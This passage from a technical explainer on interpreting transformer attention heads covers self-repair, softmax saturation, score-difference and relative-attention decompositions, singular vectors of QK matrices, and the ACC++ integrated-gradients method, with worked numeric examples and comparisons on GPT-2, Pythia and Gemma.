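T1 contributes the factor $e^2$, which cancels. T2 contributes $e^1$, and T3 contributes $e^{-1}$ and $e^{-2}$. How much the weight changes when one of these factors is removed depends on the size of the others. Assigning T2 a share of the 0.644 therefore requires a further convention, such as averaging over the orders of removal or using integrated gradients, which adds up the derivative along a path. Of A's 0.644, 0.25 belongs to none of the terms, because each position would get that much if all four scores were equal.

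A head's output can be further from additive than its weights. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three positions whose weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and whose values are 1, 1 and 0. The output is 1. If we remove the score of either of the first two positions, its attention moves to the other, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. The output changes only if we remove both scores. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair, and found it for all the inputs and language models they tested.

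They also show why gradients miss it. Let $g_k$ be the effect on the model's output $z$ of a small increase in the weight at position $k$. Combining these effects with the softmax derivatives gives

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_j} = a_j \sum_{k\neq j} a_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

If all the positions with substantial weights have the same effect on the output, every difference $g_j - g_k$ between them is zero, and the gradient is nearly zero. The score then seems unimportant even though the head relies on what these positions contain. Edin and colleagues compare this to a firing squad. If two soldiers shoot and either shot is enough to kill, the prisoner still dies when only one of them is stopped, so testing them one at a time suggests that neither is responsible.

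Because of self-repair, a term may be essential to explaining A's weight of 0.644 and still make no difference to what the head copies. If the term were removed, another position with similar content would receive the attention instead. Someone who tested only the model's output would then wrongly reject a correct explanation of the weight.

### Saturation

The derivative of an attention weight $a$ with respect to its own score is $a(1-a)$. This derivative peaks at 0.25 when $a = 0.5$ and is close to zero when $a$ is near 0 or 1. In the second case the weight is called saturated, and small changes in the scores barely move it.

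Suppose T2 added 8 to A's score instead of 1. A's score would be 10 and its weight 0.9995. The derivative of A's weight with respect to its score would be about 0.0005. Multiplying that by 8 gives an estimate that removing T2 would lower A's weight by about 0.004, but removing it would actually lower the weight by 0.600, to 0.399.

If we split this larger T2 into two feature-pair terms of 4 each, removing either one leaves A's weight at 0.973, a drop of 0.026, while removing both lowers it by 0.600, as before. An analyst who deletes terms one at a time would conclude that neither is important. A's list would rank them first and second, which is closer to the truth here. But the list can't show that half of A's lead would be enough to keep its weight high, because that depends on the scores of the competing positions.

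Because softmax saturates at the low end, a position's weight can be small even when its score is close to what a large weight requires. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives about $\log(1/\alpha)$ as the amount a score must change before a small weight $\alpha$ becomes large. C has a weight of 0.032, so the required change is $\log(1/0.032) = 3.44$, which multiplies C's exponential by 31.2 and brings its weight to 0.51. From a weight of 0.0001, the required change is 9.2. So a position that gets almost no attention on one prompt may need only a moderately large feature-pair term to dominate on the next.

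*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) showed that saturation causes errors in attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how a model's output would change if one component's activation came from a different prompt. In Pythia-12B, an open language model, the method ranked many important keys and queries far too low. In many of these cases, swapping the key or query changed an attention weight considerably, but the gradient at the original prompt was too small to reflect the change. The paper's remedy is to recompute the softmax with the new key or query and use gradients only for the steps after it. Doing this for all keys and queries takes less computation than running the model two more times. Most of the improvement for attention components came from this change, which suggests that softmax was the main source of the error.

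### What the scores of a whole row contain

Reading one score in isolation is the problem, but decomposition loses nothing if it covers the whole row. The table in the first section lists what T1, T2 and T3 each add at each of the four positions, and every weight in this section is calculated from that table.

Franco and colleagues make the same point for real models. They split the residual stream by component and by direction in the QK matrix instead of by dictionary feature, and record what each piece contributes to every score in the row. These contributions sum exactly to the row of scores, and its softmax is exactly the row of weights. In their account, a piece is important if it raises a position's score relative to the scores of competing positions, and raising the score alone isn't enough.

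The difficulty is the number of feature pairs. The Othello model has about a million per score, and a row near the end of a full game has almost 60 positions, so one row of one head has nearly 60 million pairs. Most are negligible or shared across much of the row, but an analyst can't tell which from the list for a single score. Long prompts in a large model make this worse, so it makes sense that Kamath and colleagues named the automatic search for inhibitory effects as an important direction for future work.

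### When one score is nearly enough

A's weight depends on the competing positions only through a single number, the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials:

$$a_A = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A - L)}}, \qquad L = \log\sum_{j\neq A} e^{s_j}$$

In the row of four, $L$ is 2.41, and A's score of 3 exceeds it by 0.59. If $L$ stays fixed, A's weight is a sigmoid function of A's score alone, as Kramár and colleagues note for the case where only one key varies. Any term that raises the score then also raises the weight, so A's list of terms is enough to explain a change in the weight. For example, if T2 grows from 1 to 2 and nothing else changes, A's weight rises from 0.644 to 0.831 entirely because of T2.

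$L$ is fixed when a researcher edits the key at A in one head and leaves the query and the other keys alone. It is nearly the same for two prompts that have the same competing positions with nearly the same scores. But $L$ can differ even between almost identical prompts. "18+5=23" and "18+6=23" differ in only one token, but later tokens can attend to it, so the query at "23" and some of the competing keys may differ too.

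Comparing $L$ between the prompts takes little compute, since it requires only the scores, not the features. If $L$ differs much less between the prompts than A's score does, comparing the two lists for A is reasonable. If A's score and $L$ both rise by 1, A's weight stays at 0.644, regardless of which new terms appear on its list.

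## Comparing positions by score differences

Every weight in a row has the same softmax denominator, so the denominator cancels when we divide one weight by another. For A and C in the row of four,

$$\log\frac{a_A}{a_C} = \log\frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_C}} = s_A - s_C$$

The difference between two scores therefore determines exactly how many times more attention one position gets than the other, whatever the rest of the row contains. Both scores use the same query, and each is linear in its key, so the difference is the score of a single artificial key:

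$$s_A - s_C = \frac{x_q^\top W_{QK}\,(x_A - x_C)}{\sqrt d}$$

An analyst can expand this into feature pairs as before, except that each key-side feature's activation is replaced by its activation at A minus its activation at C. A key-side feature that is equally active at both positions cancels, as does the product of any query-side feature with the key-side constant. The expansion has about as many terms as the one for a single score, and they add up exactly to the logarithm of the ratio.

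As before, rotary embeddings and differences in the normalisation factor can keep shared terms from cancelling completely.

### A against each of its rivals

The explanation of A's attention depends on which competing position, or rival, the analyst compares it with.

| A compared with | Ratio of weights | Score difference | From T1 | From T2 | From T3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 2.7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
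| B | 7.4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 20.1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

T1, the largest term on A's own list, contributes nothing here. The largest term in the comparison with C is T3, which was missing from A's list. Suppose T3 comes from a query-side feature with activation 4 and a key-side feature with activation 0 at A, 2.5 at B and 5 at C, with a coefficient of −0.1. The key-side activation at A minus that at C is −5, so T3 contributes 4 × (−5) × (−0.1) = 2. Anything that lowers another position's score appears as a positive term when A is compared with that position.

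The comparison also avoids the problem that a term's effect on a weight depends on the order in which terms are removed. Removing T2 divides each of the three ratios by $e$, whichever other terms are still present.

But a ratio says little about how much attention A gets in total. If the row gained a fifth position with a score of 10, that position would take 99.9% of the attention and A's weight would fall below 0.001, yet A would still get 20.1 times as much as C. Recovering the weight takes the differences with all the rivals:

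$$a_A = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq A} e^{-(s_A-s_j)}}$$

With differences of 1, 2 and 3, this gives 0.644 again. A complete explanation in this form needs one list for each of the other positions, which is manageable with four positions but not with thousands.

### Two names in one sentence

In some tasks, the position a head attends to has an obvious alternative. In indirect object identification (IOI), a standard test case in interpretability, a model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Earlier research on GPT-2 Small found name mover heads, which attend from the last token to a name and copy it. The natural question about such a head is why it attends to Mary rather than John.

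In one sentence of an appendix to *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) proposed splitting the difference between two positions' scores into feature pairs, but they plotted the two scores side by side. They built their features from labelled prompts instead of training a sparse autoencoder. One feature represents the indirect object's name, one the subject's name, and one the order in which the two names appear. Each feature is the average activation over the prompts that share a property, minus the overall average. Every query and key is then roughly an average vector plus three features, so a score has 16 terms instead of a million.

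In head 0 of layer 10, most of these terms are close to zero. The subject features in the query and key interact at John's position, and the order features interact at both positions. These two results fit the known circuit, in which other heads write information that steers the name movers away from the repeated name. A third interaction, between the indirect-object features in the query and key at Mary's position, was new, and its term is negative.

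The head has one term that lowers John's score and another that lowers Mary's. These terms push the difference between the two scores in opposite directions, and Makelov and colleagues conclude that the head effectively relies on the order of the names to tell them apart. The list for Mary's score alone would show a puzzling negative match on the name the head is about to copy. The other two name movers they examined, both in layer 9, don't have this negative term.

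### The average of the other positions

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, wanted a method that could run automatically on any head and any prompt, where nobody has picked out a rival in advance. They compare a position with the average of all the others. If $n$ is the number of key positions in the row, the relative attention of position $k$ is

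$$r_k = s_k - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq k} s_j$$

This is also the average of the score differences between $k$ and each rival. A's differences are 1, 2 and 3, so its relative attention is 2. T1 contributes 2 − 2 = 0. T2 contributes 1 because it is absent from the other positions. T3 is 0 at A and averages −1 over the other positions, so it contributes 0 − (−1) = 1. A short list of the largest contributions now contains T2 and T3, the two terms that matter, and omits T1.

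Relative attention is linear in the scores, so it splits exactly into terms. It is also related to the weight in one direction. As Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, their conference poster, point out, a position that gets more than an equal share of the attention always has positive relative attention. To prove this, suppose $a_k > 1/n$. The other positions then have an average weight below $1/n$, and so below $a_k$. Since weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores,

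$$e^{s_k} > \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq k}e^{s_j} \;\ge\; \exp\Big(\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq k}s_j\Big)$$

The second step uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average exponent. Taking logarithms gives $r_k > 0$.

The converse is false. If B's score rises by 3, the scores are 2, 3, 4 and 0. A's rivals now average 2, so A's relative attention is 1, but its weight is 0.242, which is less than an equal share of 0.25. Jensen's inequality gives only an upper limit on the weight:

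$$a_k \le \frac{1}{1+(n-1)\,e^{-r_k}}$$

The upper limit on A's weight is 0.711 in the original row, where the weight is 0.644, and 0.475 after the change to B. A weight reaches its upper limit only if all the other positions have the same score as each other. The only lower limit is zero, because a single high-scoring position can receive nearly all the attention while barely changing the average.

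### Singular vectors of the QK matrix

Relative attention tells an analyst what to split. Franco and Crovella also changed what to split it into. Instead of features from a trained dictionary, they use the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_{i}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top, \qquad s = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{i}(x_q\cdot u_i)\,\sigma_i\,(v_i\cdot x_k)$$

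The vectors $u_i$ are at right angles to each other, and so are the vectors $v_i$. The number $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the $i$-th piece. Each query-side direction $u_i$ interacts with only one key-side direction $v_i$, so there are no cross terms. A head in GPT-2 Small has queries and keys of length 64, so a score has at most 64 terms. There is no error term because the decomposition of the matrix is exact. The directions come from the head's weights without labels, so someone still has to find out what they stand for.

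Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick had already decomposed attention heads in this way in *Talking Heads* (2024). They found that components communicate by writing to small subspaces that later heads read. One three-dimensional subspace in GPT-2 tracks positions in a list, and the model has trouble copying the right item when the subspace has to represent too many items. The researchers mostly chose one or two singular vectors by hand.

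Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, automated the choice. They ran GPT-2 Small on 256 IOI prompts and looked at cases where a head put more than half of its attention on one token. For each case they split the score into its 64 terms and set aside the largest group of terms whose sum was zero or less, treating it as noise. Usually 20 or fewer terms remained, and often only two or three. The number was also small on 256 unrelated passages of text.

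The number of terms varied with the head's job:

- A head that attends to the previous token mainly used a single term, as one would expect if it only has to detect that two tokens are adjacent.
- Head 6 in layer 8, which helps steer the name movers away from the repeated name, consistently used about six terms.
- A head that detects repeated tokens used a broad set, which makes sense because it has to compare the tokens in every respect.

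The selected terms made it easier to see where a head's input came from. When Franco and Crovella measured how much each earlier head contributed to a name mover's query using all 64 terms, many heads had high values and the important ones didn't stand out. With only the selected terms, head 6 in layer 8 stood out clearly. Removing individual contributions from the residual stream typically changed the vector's length by less than 1%, but almost all of the removals they tested made the model worse at the task, and doubling the same contributions made it better.

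This 2024 method still decomposed single scores, so a term common to the whole row could be mistaken for signal. The 2025 method applies the same idea to relative attention. It first finds the smallest set of singular vectors whose terms add up to the relative attention. Then it divides that sum among the earlier components that wrote to the residual stream and keeps the smallest set that accounts for it. Franco and Crovella call the result attention-causal communication. The method identifies a small set of components and a small subspace. If those components had not written to that subspace, the head would not have attended to the token.

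The one-way property supports this causal claim. Removing contributions that add up to the full relative attention brings it to zero or below. A position with zero or negative relative attention has at most an equal share, so the edit must bring the weight down to $1/n$ or less. Because the converse fails, the weight may fall that far while the relative attention is still positive, in which case the method collects more components than necessary.

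Franco and Crovella report that the subspaces are consistently small and that intervening on them affects the model's performance. They repeat the procedure from head to head to trace a circuit for a single prompt in one run of the model, without sparse autoencoders or comparison prompts. These circuits agree with previously published ones about as well as circuits from other methods do. With the same procedure, they also found what they call control signals, which are responsible for attention sinks.

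The circuits are large, however. In their later paper on prompt-specific circuits, Franco and colleagues report that the 2025 method's circuit for a single IOI prompt averaged 205 nodes and 639 edges in GPT-2 Small, and 688 nodes and 7,086 edges in Gemma-2 2B. They say that the linear substitute for softmax brought in spurious components, as one would expect given that the converse fails. Their replacement, ACC++, works on the softmax weight itself.

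### Why so few terms are enough

Linear algebra doesn't guarantee that a singular vector corresponds to anything the model represents. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, asked when this happens. They trained a toy model whose features they could observe directly, together with one attention head that had to attend whenever one particular feature was in the query and another was in the key. The head's top pair of singular vectors came to align with those two features. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 feature pairs to detect, singular vectors aligned with all 20 pairs.

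They also proved a version of this result for a single pair. After training, the QK matrix has only one non-zero singular value, and its singular vectors match the two features exactly if the features are spread evenly in all directions. Real features are less evenly spread. When they made the toy features nearly as uneven as the most uneven features they had measured in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75.

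No one knows the true features of a language model, so Franco, Loughridge and Crovella tested a consequence of alignment. If a head attends to a token because of a few features, and those features lie along singular vectors, then only a few terms should be large. They argue that this should hold for the difference between two scores, but not necessarily for a single score. They followed the heads of the IOI circuit in Pythia-160M through training and found that the terms of relative attention became steadily more concentrated. By the end of training, one to four singular vectors were typically enough to account for relative attention. In GPT-2, tested on 128 prompts, a few were also enough for most heads.

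The count is the size of the smallest set of terms whose sum is at least the total, and it makes the decomposition look somewhat sparser than it is. Suppose the terms are 5, 4, −4 and −3, which add up to 2. The first term alone exceeds the total, so the count is one, although the other three are nearly as large in magnitude. By a second measure in the study, which takes the size of every term into account, positive or negative, the terms also became more concentrated during training.

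Two findings are evidence against attributing the concentration to a low-rank QK matrix, which would produce few large terms whatever the tokens contained. Some of the largest terms belonged to the smallest singular values, and the concentration disappeared when the researchers rotated the singular vectors at random while keeping the singular values. Some heads remained much less concentrated than others, perhaps because they respond to more features. In the toy model, a head that had to detect more features than it had dimensions represented some of them in overlapping directions, and for those features a single term no longer corresponded to a single feature.

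### Contrastive covariances

The singular vectors of a QK matrix cover everything the head can respond to. Lee and colleagues instead start from a property that they already suspect matters, and look for the part of the query and key vectors that carries it. For each query $q$ they take a key $k^+$ that matches the query in this property and a key $k^-$ that doesn't, with other factors held constant as far as possible. Then they average over many examples:

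$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^+)^\top\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^-)^\top\big]$$

The diagonal entries of $q k^\top$ add up to the dot product of $q$ and $k$, so the diagonal entries of $\Delta C$, divided by $\sqrt d$, add up to the average difference in score between matching and non-matching keys. Anything that all the keys share cancels out. The singular vectors of $\Delta C$ give the directions in which the property affects attention, and the number of large singular values shows how many dimensions the property occupies.

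Lee and colleagues first tested the method on small attention heads trained to retrieve an item by matching two hidden variables. The method recovered the correct number of dimensions for both variables when the head had enough dimensions to hold them. When the head was too small, the variables overlapped and the counts were wrong.

In Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, they studied heads that pick out the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits. The positive keys were the items in the category and the negative keys were the rest of the list, so the contrast is between positions in one row. Each of five categories occupied a single dimension. Swapping two items' coordinates in the resulting five-dimensional subspace moved much of the attention from one item to the other, far more than the same swap in a random subspace of equal size. Some of the attention did not move, so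 the head also uses something that the five directions don't capture.

Lee and colleagues' other case uses prompts that put nine objects in nine boxes and then ask which box holds one of them, such as the jam. A model can find the box by the object's place in the list or by the object's identity. The subspace for place in the list had two or three dimensions, and the subspace for identity had nine or ten. To isolate identity, they used a second prompt that asks about a different object, so this contrast is between prompts. Exchanging coordinates in both subspaces moved most of the attention, while doing the same in random subspaces of the same sizes had a negligible effect.

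With these subspaces they divided the scores of every token in a prompt into a part for place, a part for identity and an unexplained remainder. Because this covers the whole row, it also shows mistakes that may not be visible in the weights. In their example, the part for place wrongly favours one of the other boxes and the part for identity wrongly favours another. The size of each part depends on the order in which the analyst removes the subspaces, because any overlap counts towards the first one removed. A larger limitation is that the researcher has to name the property beforehand. The method can measure how much of a score comes from a suspected cause and how much is left over, but it can't identify the remainder.

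### Choosing the baseline

Comparing A with one other position answers a precise question exactly, and in IOI the question is obvious. Without such a question, a natural position to compare with A is the one that gets the most attention among the others. In the row of four, that is the first token, and the comparison attributes the whole score difference to T2. It misses T3, which keeps attention on B and C low. The analyst finds a term like T3 only by comparing A with a position whose attention the term keeps low, and that low attention gives no reason to choose the position.

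The average of the other positions includes every rival but counts them all equally. Suppose T3 lowered C's score by 32 instead of 2. C already received hardly any attention, so A's weight would rise only from 0.644 to 0.665. A's relative attention would rise from 2 to 12, and T3's share of it would rise from 1 to 11, while T2's would stay at 1. But removing T2 would still reduce A's weight more than removing T3 would, by 0.243 compared with 0.190.

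In a long row, the average can also hide the one rival that matters. Suppose that in a row of 1,000 positions, A has a score of 10, one rival has 9, and the other 998 have 0. A's weight is 0.71. If the rival's score includes a term of −3, then without that term A's weight would be only 0.12. Yet the term contributes only 3/999, or 0.003, to A's relative attention of 9.99, so it would be too small to list. When A is compared with the rival alone, the term contributes 3 to a score difference of 1. The case is realistic because a head with nothing useful to attend to normally puts its weight on the first token, which is then the main rival of any other position.

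A contrasting prompt is a better baseline when the question is about a particular change in the text, such as the replacement of "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" in the HeadVis example. Subtracting a token's score in one prompt from its score in the other removes whatever the two prompts have in common, but leaves out any change in the competing scores. Comparing the score differences of two positions across the two prompts deals with this:

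$$(s_A - s_C) - (s'_A - s'_C) = \log\frac{a_A/a_C}{a'_A/a'_C}$$

where the primes mark the second prompt. This removes both what the two positions share and what the two prompts share. It requires a pair of prompts whose tokens line up and which differ only in the factor of interest, and the analyst still has to choose C.

When a question names an alternative position or prompt, that alternative is the right baseline. For automatic tracing, the average score is convenient because it is linear in the scores and doesn't require choosing an alternative, but its rankings are unreliable in rows with very low scores or a single strong competitor. Using $L$, the logarithm of the sum of the other positions' exponentiated scores, as the baseline would give A's weight exactly, but $L$ is not linear in the scores, so it doesn't split into a sum of feature-pair terms.

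## Attributing the softmax weight itself

Dividing an attention weight among terms requires a convention. ACC++, which Franco and colleagues built to replace the method based on relative attention, uses integrated gradients. This technique starts from a row with equal weights, moves in small steps to the row the model computed, and credits each term with the changes it causes along the way. ACC++ then removes the terms with the most credit until the head no longer attends much to the chosen position.

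### ACC++ step by step

The analyst picks a head, and a query position and key position with a high attention weight between them. ACC++ splits the residual stream into the outputs of all earlier components, and splits each output along the singular vectors of the head's QK matrix. Each component's output along one singular direction is a candidate signal. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small has 118 earlier components and 64 directions, or about 7,500 candidates. The 2025 method chose directions first and components afterwards. ACC++ pairs them from the start, so it can keep one direction of a component's output and drop the rest.

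Rotary embeddings would normally require a different QK matrix for every distance between tokens. Franco and colleagues move the rotation, and any query or key bias, into the vectors on either side of the matrix, so each head needs only one set of singular vectors. This works if the head's query and key matrices have full rank, and their checks support that assumption for the models in the study.

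The next step is to build a contribution matrix $C$ with one row per candidate and one column per key position. The entry $C_{mj}$ is the amount that candidate $m$ adds to the score of position $j$, so each column sums to that position's score. The table of T1, T2 and T3 in the first section is such a matrix with its rows and columns swapped.

ACC++ does this separately for the query side and the key side. A query-side candidate is part of the query, which interacts with every key. A key-side candidate is what a component wrote in one direction at every key position, so removing it changes the competing keys as well as the chosen one.

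Integrated gradients then multiplies every score in the row by a number $t$ that rises from 0 to 1. At $t=0$ all the scores are zero and each of the $n$ positions has a weight of $1/n$. At $t=1$ the row is the real one. If $p_j(t)$ is the weight of position $j$ on the way, the credit that candidate $m$ gets for A's weight is

$$\text{credit}_m = \int_0^1 p_A(t)\Big(C_{mA} - \sum_j C_{mj}\,p_j(t)\Big)\,dt$$

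where the entries of $C$ already include the division by $\sqrt d$. The first term in the brackets is what the candidate adds to A's score. The sum is what it adds to the scores in the row on average, with each position counted in proportion to its current weight. A candidate therefore gains credit while it raises A's score by more than this average. The factor $p_A(t)$ completes the softmax derivative, and the integral adds up the effects along the path. Franco and colleagues approximate it with 64 steps. The credits of all the candidates add up to A's weight minus $1/n$.

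The bracket also equals $\sum_j p_j(t)\,(C_{mA}-C_{mj})$, which is an average of the previous section's score differences, weighted by each position's attention. Relative attention instead weights every rival equally. In the previous section's row of 1,000 positions, a term of −3 on the one strong rival contributed only 0.003 to a relative attention of 9.99. Integrated gradients attributes 0.16 of A's rise from 0.001 to 0.71 to the same term.

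In the last step, ACC++ removes the candidate with the highest credit, recomputes the softmax, and repeats this until A's weight falls below $k/n$. It doesn't update the credits between removals, and it returns the removed candidates as the explanation. To trace a circuit, ACC++ starts from the components that directly affect the model's answer and repeats the procedure for each head it reaches.

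An equal share of the attention is $1/n$, so $k$ sets how many equal shares count as attending. A lower $k$ gives larger circuits. To choose $k$, Franco and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by the number of positions in its row and plotted the cumulative distribution. The curves for GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B all bend between 1.5 and 2.5. Franco and colleagues used $k = 2.5$ for indirect object identification (IOI) and $k = 1.5$ for a multilingual version of the task. They describe the choice as a heuristic and leave a principled rule to future work.

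### Credit in the row of four

With four equal scores, A's weight would be 0.25. It is actually 0.644, so the three terms have a rise of 0.394 to share.

| Term | Integrated gradients | Gradient at the real row | Drop if removed alone | Average over orders of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T2 | 0.234 | 0.229 | 0.244 | 0.235 |
| T3 | 0.160 | 0.097 | 0.169 | 0.159 |
| Total | 0.394 | 0.327 | 0.413 | 0.394 |

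T1 gets exactly zero because it adds 2 to A's score and 2 to the average at every step of the path. T3 adds nothing to A's score but gets 0.160 because it lowers the average.

The set of terms that ACC++ returns depends on $k$. With $k = 2.5$, the threshold is 0.625. Removing T2 lowers A's weight to 0.399, so ACC++ stops and T2 is the whole explanation. With $k = 1.5$, the threshold is 0.375, which is still below 0.399, so ACC++ removes T3 as well. T3 has about 40% of the credit in both cases, which is a good reason to report the credits together with the removed set.

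Integrated gradients also handles saturation. In the earlier example where T2 adds 8 to A's score, the gradient at the real row attributes only 0.004 to T2. Integrated gradients attributes 0.68 to it, because the path passes through rows in which A's weight is still sensitive to its score. If we split T2 into two terms of 4, each gets 0.34. Deleting either alone would barely lower the weight, but ACC++ continues after the first deletion and removes both.

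### Smaller circuits and readable signals

Franco and colleagues compared ACC++ with the 2025 method on IOI, on completing a year range with a later year, and on choosing a gendered pronoun. These are five of the comparisons, with the average circuit size for a single prompt:

| Task | Model | Nodes, 2025 method | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, 2025 method | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
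| IOI | GPT-2 Small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Later year | GPT-2 Small | 176 | 45 | 594 | 81 |
| Pronoun | Gemma-2 2B | 121 | 8 | 806 | 7 |

The smaller circuits agree with published ones about as well as the larger circuits do. Most signals use one singular direction. Removing signals changed IOI performance more than removing random ones, although the residual stream hardly changed.

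Part of the reduction may come from ACC++'s easier target. The 2025 method removed enough to bring a weight down to $1/n$ or less, while ACC++ stops once an IOI weight falls below $2.5/n$. In the row of four, ACC++ with $k=2.5$ removes only T2, but the older target would also require removing T3. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of using the true softmax.

The signals have no labels, so Franco and colleagues had a language model write a short description of each one from the 40 passages where it was strongest. A judge model then used the description to distinguish 20 of those passages from 20 random ones. They counted a signal as interpretable if the judge accepted the description significantly more often for the strong passages than for the random ones. By this test, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

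Even a vague description can pass this test. The judge's median accuracy was 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 in the three models, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Features from sparse autoencoders scored 0.76 in earlier research. The share was also lowest in the largest model, so these results give little reason to expect readable signals in much larger ones.

Some of the descriptions help explain attention. In one IOI prompt, Jack and Kelly go to a garden and Jack gives someone a basketball. Four heads in GPT-2 Small mark "Kelly" with a signal that the language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 6 in layer 8 writes the same feature at the final "to", and name mover head 9 in layer 9 attends from "to" to "Kelly" because the two match. When the indirect object comes first in the sentence, there is no such match, and the name mover relies on vaguer cues about sentence structure.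 Makelov and colleagues had also found that a name mover relies on the order of the names.

The circuits for the two orders form separate clusters in GPT-2 Small. In Pythia-160M, the clusters follow the wording of the prompt instead. In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits cluster first by sentence template and then by language. Circuits for related languages were more alike, but this finding is based on only six language pairs.

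ACC++ can also reveal steps that attribution graphs with frozen attention omit. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Gemma-2 2B answers "Austin". In the ACC++ circuit, the MLP in layer 17 writes a signal at the last token that directs a head in layer 18 toward geographic associations. The head attends to "Dallas" and moves "Austin" to the last token. But ACC++ traces only through attention, so it can't explain why the MLP wrote that signal.

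### Credit to terms and credit to positions

The formula can also divide the credit among key positions, by treating each position's score as a separate contribution. However, the result then depends on an arbitrary constant. Subtracting 2 from every score in the row of four leaves all the weights unchanged, both in the real row and at every step of the path, but it changes the credit of every position:

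| Position | Score | Credit | Score minus 2 | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 2 | −0.238 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 3 | 0.703 | 1 | 0.234 |
| B | 1 | −0.070 | −1 | 0.070 |
| C | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.089 |

Both columns of credits add up to 0.394, apart from rounding. B seems to lower A's weight with the raw scores but raise it after the subtraction.

To see why, suppose we add $c$ to every score. Each position's credit is its score multiplied by the softmax derivative, added up along the path. The changes in credit are therefore

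$$\text{A: } +c\int_0^1 p_A(1-p_A)\,dt, \qquad \text{any other position } j\text{: } -c\int_0^1 p_A\,p_j\,dt$$

These changes add up to zero because $1-p_A$ is the sum of the other weights. A score of zero has no special meaning, so a position's credit is meaningful only if the analyst states what its score is compared with.

Credit to terms doesn't have this problem. Adding $c$ to every score amounts to adding a new term with the same entry in every column. Like T1, this term gets zero credit. The other terms' credits don't change, because their entries and the weights along the path stay the same.

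Models with a learned bias in the softmax denominator, such as gpt-oss, are again an exception. In these models, a term that raises every token's score equally shifts attention from the bias to the tokens, so it correctly gets positive credit.

### Starting point, path and order

The credits explain why A gets more than an equal share of the attention. An equal share is a convenient starting point because any row of identical scores gives the same credits, but an idle head usually attends to the first token rather than to all tokens equally.

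The attribution can also start from the row of a contrasting prompt. If that prompt had T1 and T3 but not T2, A's weight there would be 0.399. T2 would then get all the credit for the rise of 0.244, and T3 would get none. This doesn't contradict the earlier credit of 0.160 for T3, because the attribution now explains why A gets more attention than it did on the other prompt.

The credits also depend on the path. Multiplying the scores by $t$ is the same as raising the softmax temperature to $1/t$, which flattens the weights. The rows along the path may not correspond to any text the model could read. If we instead add the terms one at a time, the credits depend on the order, as they did for removal. Averaging over both orders gives almost the same result as integrated gradients, even if T2 adds 8. With 7,500 candidates, averaging over all orders is impossible, while integrated gradients needs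 only about 64 evaluations of the softmax.

Credit can differ from the effect of removal. If T2 adds 8, T3 gets a credit of 0.07, but removing T3 would lower A's weight by only 0.0005. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) cites a relevant theorem. If an attribution method is linear and its credits add up to the total, as with integrated gradients, it can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model responds to local changes in its input.

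ACC++ is partly protected from poor credits because it uses them only to decide the order of removal. It checks the actual weight after each removal, and removing every candidate would bring the weight to $1/n$, so it always reaches the threshold. A poor order can make the explanation longer than necessary, but removing the resulting set still lowers the weight to the threshold.

The order could also be learned. Arora and colleagues train one score for each component of a model. At every training step they choose a random number of components to keep, replace the activations of the rest with those from another prompt, and adjust the scores to preserve the model's answer. Because the number varies, training produces a single ranking that has to work for circuits of any size. They prove that, with simple gradient descent, the first training step gives a version of integrated gradients in expectation,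 so further training can be seen as correcting the ranking from the first step.

On a public benchmark for finding circuits, which measures effects on the model's output, their method scored 5.6 on average, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Applying the same idea to a single attention weight would require training a ranking for every head and position of interest, which would take far more compute than calculating the credits once.

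### Gradients at the real row

The least compute-intensive way to attribute through the softmax is to take its derivative at the row the model computed. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses this derivative to trace an output back to queries and keys. Its formula is equivalent to the one Edin and colleagues used to explain attention self-repair, in which a score matters if its position has substantial weight and its value is more useful than the head's average output. When the target is A's weight, the second column of numbers in the table of credits comes from this derivative. It underestimates T3 because B and C have little attention in the row the model computed, and it fails badly when A's weight is saturated.

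AtP*, the correction for saturation by Kramár and colleagues, recomputes the softmax instead. For a query, it combines the keys from the original prompt with the query from a second prompt and calculates the new weights $a'_j$. The estimated effect on the output $z$ is

$$\sum_j (a'_j - a_j)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j}$$

A key takes more computation because it affects the row of every later token that can attend to it. The naive computation for all keys grows with the cube of the text's length, but an efficient version grows only with the square.

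AtP* attributes effects to a whole query or key rather than to the terms inside it. Applying its softmax recomputation to single terms would give the effect of removing each one separately. These effects don't add up to the total, and they can miss terms that compensate for each other's removal.

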